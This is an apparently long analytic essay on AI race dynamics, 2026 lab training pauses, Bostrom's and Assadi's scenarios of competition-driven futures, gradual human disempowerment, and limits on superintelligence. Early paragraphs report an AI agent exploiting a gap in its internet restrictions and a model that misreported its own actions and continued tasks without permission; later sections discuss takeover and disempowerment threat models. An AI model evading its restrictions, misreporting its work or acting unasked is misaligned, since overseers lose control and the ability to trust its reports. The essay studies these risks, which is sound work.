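A more direct test came in 2026, when the laboratories themselves began to slow down. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that count as critical under the company's own rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, and the stricter security brought significant costs and delays.

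So a leading firm in a race can slow down somewhat for the sake of safety, even at some disadvantage to itself. That counts against the crudest view of competition, in which no one can ever slow down, but it is consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who accept that delay is possible. A fortnight is also a very short delay.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after an AI agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI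 risk* (2026) presents both decisions as examples of pacing. The cancelled release is the weaker example, because a model that misreports its own actions is a poor product, which a company might withhold for commercial reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and the company hoped to train the same underlying model further and build later releases on it.

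A rival laboratory, Anthropic, delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The two firms slowed down in the same year for their own reasons, not by joint decision.

The distinction matters because a capability first arrives when the fastest laboratory still working reaches it. Suppose four laboratories would reach some capability in months 10, 11, 12 and 13. If the leader alone stops for six months, the capability arrives in month 11, one month late. If all four stop for six months, it arrives in month 16. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes the first situation.

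*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. Caution may not have been OpenAI's only reason to consider slowing down, because it was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a joint body to set safety standards, which they hope to form by early 2027.

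The most ambitious proposal came at the start of December, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared standards to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. Firms would have to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that society should decide how far superintelligence may go, and that common rules would keep careful firms from losing ground to careless ones. This would be deliberate steering if it worked, but InfoCom reports that they left open who would enforce the limits. They would also rely heavily on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and may be poorly suited to the task. OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss the gains that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published.

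### Strong, weak and conditional determinism

"Technological determinism" covers at least three claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

*Strong determinism* is the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses. Barnett and colleagues state it near the start of their essay. It is probably false, because too many societies left usable inventions unused for centuries, and subsidies and wars have made particular technologies arrive sooner. Barnett and colleagues themselves defend a narrower claim later, when they discuss bans.

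*Weak determinism* is the claim that the laws of physics and existing inventions limit what can be invented next, and that most important capabilities will eventually arrive if research continues. This is close to Bostrom's conjecture and may well be true, but it offers little guidance to people alive today because it is compatible with a delay of ten years or three hundred.

*Conditional determinism* is Dafoe's position with one condition added. A technology becomes very hard to refuse when it gives its users a large advantage, when they can use that advantage against those who refuse, and when nobody can enforce an agreement among all the competitors. This position fits the evidence best. It explains why Japan could do without guns for two centuries but then suddenly needed them, and why bans on printing and encryption failed while cloning has stayed off the market.

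All three conditions hold for advanced AI in December 2026, so premise 1 is true of it today. People could most plausibly change the last condition. Bostrom's singleton would remove it, and Assadi's conditions for a chosen future are also relevant to it. The laboratories' planned standards body would weaken this condition only if the body could bind firms that had not helped to found it.

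## How competition could produce a future no one would choose

If people cannot refuse a technology that gives their rivals a decisive advantage, what happens to the things they value depends partly on whether those things help anyone compete. Premise 4 is that nothing in the process favours what people value. Bostrom's 2004 paper defends this premise by attacking the Panglossian view that past progress is a reason to trust the future. He objects that past success may have been luck, but this only removes a reason for confidence. He also objects that a good trend may stop, which requires an explanation of how it could.

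Bostrom describes two cases in which minds and organisations keep becoming more complex and capable, but everything people care about disappears. He leaves out sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler.

### Outsourcing the mind

Both scenarios involve *uploads*, which are human minds recreated on a computer by scanning a brain's neurons and their connections and simulating them. An upload can copy itself. Engineers gradually learn to separate its abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own, and later it can rent language too. Eventually it hires an executive module that reads its goals and runs its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do all this themselves are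 like people who grow their own vegetables. They do no harm, but they are less efficient and fall behind the uploads that rent.

At the end of this process there may be no conscious beings left. Bostrom imagines a society full of structures more intelligent and intricate than anything that exists today, but with nobody to benefit from its wealth. He compares these structures to corporations, which people value only for what they do for human beings. He objects to this future because the machines feel nothing, not because they have replaced biological humans. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

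The scenario assumes that splitting minds into separate modules is efficient. Bostrom concedes that it may not be, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module so closely that bundles of roughly human size work best. Firms face a similar trade-off when they decide which services to buy and which to keep in-house. But he sees no reason to be confident of this. Human minds suit the limits of human brains, which can't swap modules or send each other large amounts of data, and the best design without those limits could be very different.

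The scenario also assumes that unconscious systems can do the work. In the 2023 Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says the economist Robin Hanson thinks a great many kinds of system are conscious. If Hanson is right, the society would contain conscious beings. There is no agreed test for consciousness that could settle the question.

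In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake, and he thinks this is because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In the future, the fittest way of life might instead be endless repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He calls conscious agents who keep these interests *eudaemonic*.

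Assadi adds that digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of doing it badly. If joy and fear raise output equally, competition would favor neither, though the resulting lives would be very different.

### Why the present may be a poor guide

People today don't behave as natural selection would favour. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that human desires evolved in other conditions and have not adapted to present ones. If technology stopped changing for long enough, he expects people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, a Christian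 group that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman.

Average income rises only when output grows faster than population. It has done so for about two centuries, partly because people want few children and children take about fifteen years to mature. Uploaded human minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would be adults. Suppose output doubled every year, far faster than any economy has grown, while the number of uploads doubled every month. After one year, the population would be 4,096 times as large, and average income would have fallen to 1/2,048 of its starting level.

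A shortage of resources would soon halt the copying, but only when most uploads earned barely enough to keep running. Settling space would not prevent this, because even if civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the resources within its reach would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, while unrestricted copying is exponential. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep pushing workers' living standards back down. Bostrom argues that the past two hundred years don't refute Malthus, because the conditions that prevented this may be temporary.

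Even if most uploads had no wish to multiply, the few that did would soon be the majority, as long as nobody limited copying.

One hopeful reply is that people danced, joked and decorated themselves long before anyone was rich, so these activities can't be just a luxury of the present. Bostrom accepts this and considers the usual evolutionary explanation, that displays that take a lot of resources are hard to fake. A sickly peacock can't grow a magnificent tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. Future agents might keep art and play for the same reason, to prove qualities that others can't observe directly.

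He doubts that this would be enough. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. There may also be easier ways to prove one's qualities. A bank already judges an applicant's wealth by his statements rather than his watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Some extravagant displays also aren't worth keeping. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth, and future agents might do something similar instead of writing songs. The point about auditors is probably the strongest, but it applies better to wealth or processing speed than to inventiveness, which may still be easiest to prove by inventing something.

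### Growing richer and still losing

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one type of agent can outcompete another. The outcompeted type can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive, perhaps with no drop in numbers, while its share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that players spend part of their income on music and friends, and that their wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. Strivers reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent. Players start with 99 per cent of all wealth. After t years, the ratio of the players' wealth to the strivers' is

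99 × (1.04/1.05)^t

The ratio of the players' wealth to the other group's falls to 1 after about 480 years. After another 480 years, players own 1 per cent of the total. Their share shrinks even though they grow richer every year and nobody takes anything from them. When the two groups are level, players own about 150 million times as much as they did at the start.

Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because strivers have used up resources that players would have used more meaningfully. That judgement depends on what the strivers' lives are worth and on whether players could have obtained the resources. He grants that non-eudaemonic agents could do good on balance if they increased total resources enough, as useful robots that own property might.

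Growth by a factor of 150 million also can't go on forever. Once every resource within reach has an owner, one group can expand only by acquiring what the other has, and decline can turn into extinction. Bostrom doubts that players could protect their property indefinitely, since richer rivals might seize it or get the law changed. But he doesn't think extinction would be certain in an open conflict, because there would probably be many shifting alliances rather than one army of players and one of strivers. If advanced minds could commit permanently to an alliance, players who joined the winning side would be safe.

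Bostrom argues that voluntary funding for players runs into the free-rider problem. A million people might each want players to exist in the distant future, but each can see that a single contribution makes almost no difference. So they all spend their money on other things, and the players disappear, although everyone would have preferred to pay a share and keep them.

### Three ways to keep the choice open

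Assadi's term *evolutionary future* covers these scenarios and many others. The test is whether people would have chosen the direction in advance, so those who later live in such a future may be content with it because their preferences will have adapted. The term doesn't cover a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied, or competition that someone has set up on purpose, such as a market created by a government.

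Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which the writer Jared Diamond called "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody made the decision. He told Hear This Idea that his reading of the evidence is only plausible, since no early farmers left memoirs explaining what they would have preferred.

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

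A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. No such government has ever existed, and it would also have to last. Even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

Under *strong multilateral coordination*, states, or whatever succeeds them, might make and enforce rules together without a ruler above them. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each day, every fisher moved on by one spot. They needed no police, because anyone who found an intruder in his spot had good reason to object.

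States find this harder, partly because they can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they consider dividing the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead. The division would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. The weaker country may therefore prefer to fight now. Assadi thinks future technology might make promises easier to verify but might equally make deception easier.

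If defense has a strong advantage over attack, groups can protect themselves easily and ignore their competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may be an example. They could keep foraging while farmers took over the mainland, because ships could not yet reach them.

This third condition prevents only one of Bostrom's two kinds of defeat. A good defence protects what a group already has, but not its share of what nobody owns yet. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi grants that even if violence were impossible and whoever reached a star first could keep it for ever, selection could still favour those most obsessed with grabbing stars. He adds that the obsession might not matter much if others could grab stars just as fast and enjoy them later. The answer to Carlsmith's question of whether good values can compete depends largely on whether this is possible.

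### A lower bound on losing the choice

None of the three conditions guarantees that humanity will choose its future, since a world government might simply let competition run. But Assadi cannot see how anyone could choose it if all three were absent. If he is right, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three will be absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

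Suppose someone puts these at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The product is 0.21, so this person should think an evolutionary future has at least a 21 per cent chance. This assumes that no earlier event rules that future out. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI before then, the figure falls to about 19 per cent.

The result falls below 1 per cent if any one of the numbers is small enough, or if several are fairly small. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a world government, and keeps the other two numbers at 0.6 and 0.5, gets 0.3 per cent. Setting each number at 0.2 gives 0.8 per cent, which means being 80 per cent sure of a world government, 80 per cent sure of strong coordination if no world government forms, and 80 per cent sure of a defensive advantage if both of those fail. Assadi concludes that only someone with a specific set of confident beliefs can dismiss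 the possibility.

The second number, 0.2, implies 80 per cent confidence, which is harder to justify than it looks. If states never form a world government, it will probably be because they want different things and don't trust one another's promises, which would obstruct other forms of coordination too. Raising the second number to 0.6 for this reason triples the result to 2.4 per cent.

The 21 per cent bound applies in full only if competition is certain to determine the future when all three conditions are absent. Someone who thinks this only 80 per cent likely should reduce the bound to about 17 per cent.

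The other weakness matters more for premise 4. An evolutionary future is by definition one that almost no one would have chosen, but the three conditions concern whether anyone *could* choose. Assadi told Hear This Idea that one can be true without the other, and that he is mainly interested in whether choice is possible. So the 21 per cent includes some futures that nobody chose but that people today would have been glad to see. The risk of losing what people value could therefore be a good deal smaller than 21 per cent, which measures the risk of losing control.

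### When institutions no longer depend on people

Competition often serves human values because humans have the money. Many car buyers, for example, will pay extra for safety, so carmakers compete to provide it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens when humans no longer have the money. Their scenario is closer to the present than Bostrom's because it doesn't require uploads, only that AI keeps getting better at the things people do.

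They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and the share of output paid to workers has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that pay would stop going to workers, who would then have much less to spend.

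Governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Suppose closing the universities would cut wages by a tenth. A government that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 9 per cent of its revenue by closing them. If wage taxes supplied only 5 per cent, it would lose 0.5 per cent. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders to fire on a crowd, and automating their jobs would remove that restraint.

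The comparison with oil states does not show that such a decline is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although its government also still taxes wages.

Culture has been restrained in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea however much it harmed people.

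Kulveit and colleagues think that one institution's attempt to correct another can make things worse. If the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, it prevents poverty, but people then depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them. The firms that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

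The outcome could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people are rich but decide very little, like the players after a thousand years. Or it could be *absolute disempowerment*, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs of something similar in individuals. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The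 cause is unclear, and the kind of people who send in ratings may have changed.

Users also gave these conversations more approval than average. Developers use people's ratings to train their models, so selection may favour answers that please users at the time, even if users later regret them. The study offers little evidence about institutions, but Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort their users' judgement, they suggest, more and more of the world's work could fail to reflect what those users care about.

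Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, because people respond to what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it does, and the course of events could split, reverse or change abruptly.

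Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that people and firms who hold out will lose to those who don't. This explains how resistance might fail, but neither they nor Jedlička show whether it would. Timing probably matters most. A strike is powerful while employers need the strikers, so opponents of the change would have much more leverage early on than later.

### Uncompetitive habits

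Competition may not seem this powerful in the modern world. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. Old constitutions and religions persist without any obvious advantage, and many people choose not to have children.

Assadi accepts that such practices are widespread but argues that they depend on wealth. A subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are may go hungry, whereas a comfortable person can hold almost any opinion about a distant war without suffering for it. Hanson calls the present a "dream time" for this reason. It will end if the population grows faster than the economy. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he thinks economic growth must eventually slow because the laws of nature are fixed, so there is probably a best way to do most things, and improvements will become smaller as people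 approach it.

The argument also depends on population continuing to grow. Groups with many children, such as the Amish, may one day make up most of humanity, but Assadi treats the question as open and recommends research that disputes this. The case for continued growth is stronger for digital minds, which could multiply without broad agreement. Life at subsistence might not be miserable, since in one common usage "Malthusian" only means that the population has stopped growing.

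Another objection is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to have much effect. Suppose a practice gives its followers 1 per cent faster growth each year for 50 years. The ratio of followers to others rises by about 64 per cent. If a new technology then turns the advantage into an equal disadvantage for the next 50 years, the ratio returns to its starting value.

Assadi replies that technological change may slow down, which would give selection time to work. But selection among digital minds could work without a slowdown. If they copied themselves every hour, even a small advantage could spread within weeks, before the next technology arrived. Some traits also help under almost any technology. For example, an agent that reinvests everything it earns will usually outgrow one that doesn't.

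### Fit and good

Even if competition determines the future, the result might be good. The world today is largely a product of evolution, and it contains much that people value. Kulveit and colleagues point out that although natural selection does not select for welfare itself, animals usually have to be healthy and free of severe distress to reproduce. Assadi told Hear This Idea that if well-being consists in getting what one wants, evolved creatures may do fairly well, because desires are useful only if they are sometimes satisfied. He guessed that an evolutionary future would be "probably better than nothing".

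Assadi still thinks it could be an existential catastrophe. It would be strange if fitness and goodness always went together. If the best possible futures are enormously better than merely good ones, a process that doesn't select for goodness will probably fall far short of them. Assadi calls such a shortfall value erosion, a term he credits to Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020). An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Value erosion*, uses the term more narrowly, for the spread of countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values. Under Assadi's definition, even a pleasant future could count.

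But most chosen futures would probably fail the same test. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000, the one that competition would produce is worth 10, and the one that a real world government would choose is worth 20. Both fall at least 98 per cent short of the best. Someone deciding whether to restrain competition needs to know how these two futures compare with each other, but Assadi leaves the quality of an evolutionary future to later work.

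## What an unprecedented intelligence could accomplish

The scenarios of competition between advanced minds assume that such minds can exist and that they can do a great deal. Premise 2 covers only their existence, stating that continued development produces intelligences far beyond human intelligence. These intelligences would matter much less if everything they tried to do had to wait for slow experiments, scarce materials or people's permission.

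### Speed, copies and quality of thought

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a machine could surpass human minds. It could think as people do but much faster, it could consist of a large number of smaller minds that together outperform any existing group, or it could think better than people do. He regards the three as equivalent in practice because a machine with one of these advantages could help to develop the others, although the differences would matter a lot until it had done so.

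The simplest advantage such an intelligence could have is speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI models that absorb information and act 10 to 100 times as fast as people. At 100 times human speed, ten years of thinking would take about five weeks.

Anyone who trains one expert AI can copy it to get a thousand experts, because each copy keeps the original's memory. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast the number of copies could grow. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these multiply the number of copies that can be run by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If that growth lasted a decade,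 someone who can run one copy of a model today could run ten billion. They caution that better models may each need more computing power, which would reduce the number.

Copies help most when the work divides into parts. In September 2026, OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort cost millions of dollars and took about a week. If each agent had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the proof, at least one of the 10,000 would almost certainly succeed. But copies of one model aren't independent, because if its training has left it unable to find the right approach, every copy will miss it.

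Teams of AI agents can look more inventive than they are. In May 2026, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that simple operating systems are a common student project, so there are plenty of examples online to copy. Google released neither the code nor the logs. Rabanser and colleagues still accept that teams of agents can now work for very long periods without getting stuck. Genewein and colleagues mention a larger job, in which agents translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Translation suits agents well because the new program can be tested against the old one.

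Quality of thought is harder to measure, but we can compare it with speed. A chess player who looks ten moves ahead, with 30 possible moves at each step, has about 590 trillion sequences to examine. A player with good enough judgement to discard all but three moves at each step has only 59,049. A player without that judgement would have to be ten billion times faster to keep up. This is why Genewein and colleagues attribute most breakthroughs to more efficient search rather than brute force.

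Because copying makes it hard to distinguish one mind from many, they call an AI superintelligent only if it can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count what many copies can do together.

### What physics permits

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T gives off at least

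E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a machine that used all of it could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at the same price would pay for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

This isn't quite a limit on thinking, because a colder machine gives off less heat per erased bit, and some operations erase nothing. A NOT gate, for example, only flips a bit, and flipping it again restores the original, whereas an AND gate turns two bits into one, so it loses information and has to give off heat. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recalls that von Neumann thought every logical operation had to give off this much heat, and that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can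 be done in reversible steps. In practice, a computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

Lloyd's own limit on speed is that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For a one-kilogram computer that converted its entire mass to energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. That computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, though he doesn't promise that anyone will ever build such a computer. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is within the usual range of estimates, that kilogram could do the work of 10²⁵ brains.

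The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. Light takes a little over eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. For a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, that delay would feel like sixteen years. If its parts were that far apart, they would have to make most decisions separately, so it would be more like a group of colonies that exchange letters than a single thinker.

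None of these limits is anywhere near the human level. They rule out infinite intelligence, which premise 2 does not need.

### Problems that stay hard

Some mathematical limits apply to any computer, however fast. For example, no program can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. This limit doesn't rule out answering the question for most programs that people care about.

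Other problems are solvable but may take too long. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) explains the main open question, known as P versus NP. Some problems, such as sudoku, have answers that are easy to check. Nobody knows whether all such problems can also be solved quickly. If they can, most encryption would fail, and finding the best drug design or delivery route could become much easier.

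The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. If the Sun-powered machine erased one bit per combination, it would take almost 400,000 years to try them all for a formula with 200 variables, and each extra variable would double the time. More power is of little use here, but a better method could greatly reduce the time.

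Until October 2026, most computer scientists believed the method could be improved only so far. According to the *exponential time hypothesis*, solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ > 0. One of OpenAI's models then proved the hypothesis false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it the next day in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the day OpenAI published.

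Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new method is still not fast in the sense that P versus NP requires. For n = 10,000, an exponential time such as 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰¹ steps, a subexponential time such as 2^√n is about 10³⁰, and a polynomial time such as n³ is 10¹². These figures are illustrations, not the running time of the new method. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

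Still, hundreds of papers had relied on this supposed limit, which nobody had proved. A list of things a superintelligence could never compute should separate what mathematicians have proved impossible from what they have merely failed to do. Genewein and colleagues add that even proven limits often concern the worst case, while good approximate answers to everyday cases can be quick to compute.

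### Pinball

Chaos is a different obstacle, because it can defeat prediction even when the rules are simple and known. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball that bounces between three round disks. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are L = 5 centimetres wide. A small error in where the ball strikes a curved disk changes its direction, and the error in direction grows into a larger error in position on the way to the next disk. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5. After N bounces,

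error ≥ 5ᴺ × initial error

If the ball's initial position is off by the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. By then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Until instruments reach that limit, making them a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

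*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a companion piece from the research group AI Impacts, concludes that chaotic systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence". *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that if chaos made planning useless, it would do so for people too, yet people have achieved a lot in a chaotic world.

Heninger partly answers this himself by noting that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, so they rarely need to know where it will be after 12 bounces. A reader's reply in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that advanced AI could choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. It could also intervene. Someone who could measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre, and correct its path just as precisely after every four bounces, could keep the error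 below a millimetre indefinitely. Chaos firmly limits forecasting from a distance, but it is much less of a limit for an agent that can keep observing and correcting, provided the agent is present and has sensors and a way to act on the system.

### Waiting for the world

Amodei adapts an idea from economics and asks about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task. More intelligence may help little if something else is missing, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Besides physical law and chaos, he names three things that can limit a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, and constraints from human beings.

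A drug might need ten years to develop, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. If AI did the thinking 100 times faster, the drug would take six years and two weeks. Doing it a million times faster would save only about two more weeks.

Missing data can stop progress. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

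He expects these obstacles to weaken over time, because intelligence can also be used to find ways around them. For example, a laboratory method that replaced an animal experiment would shorten the six years. This makes him optimistic about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see its use.

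The late discoveries are good evidence that more intelligence would have helped in those cases, but weaker evidence for a tenfold rate of discovery in future, because clever researchers may use up the overlooked opportunities and then have to wait for experiments.

Human beings impose a different kind of constraint. Medical trials need willing patients, new factories need permits, and people take time to change their habits. Amodei observes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get around these constraints. An agent that didn't care about consent could move faster, so a slow pace of change would partly be a sign that human values still had some influence.

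### How far the returns go

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone. They think intelligence can accomplish a great deal. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they give the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose human opponents can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, they expect an AI that steers events in the real world to get predictable results by surprising methods.

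Chess is a favourable case, however. Both players can see the whole position, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself without waiting for anything. Stockfish also needs pieces to win, and with only a king against a king and queen, it loses to any competent club player. The comparison therefore doesn't tell us what resources a superintelligence would start with or how quickly it could get more.

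In a 2026 interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, Amodei accepted that the ceiling in chess is extremely high, but said that "the real world has a lot of limiters". He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as curing disease, because at some point one has to try things. Readers discuss the interview in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*.

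Several of those readers object that nobody knows how few experiments a superintelligence would need. One argues that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so experiments mostly save calculation. Another replies that nobody can learn what a dog is from those laws alone, because facts about living things depend on billions of years of accidents and have to be observed.

Suppose a biologist has a million equally likely explanations for a disease, and each experiment takes three months and answers one yes-or-no question. Even a perfect reasoner needs about 20 experiments, one after another, which takes five years. But a better-designed experiment might have a thousand possible results, in which case two experiments would be enough and the answer would come in six months. Or the reasoner might notice that existing data already rules out all but a few explanations.

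AIXI, an abstract agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, is a theoretical ideal for such reasoning. It begins with every hypothesis that a computer could simulate and gives each an initial weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI then updates the weights as observations arrive. No method makes fewer prediction errors when averaged over all these possible worlds. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and even AIXI has to make observations. Intelligence can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but only as far as the information in the existing data permits. Neither side has measured how much unused information today's biology papers and databases contain.

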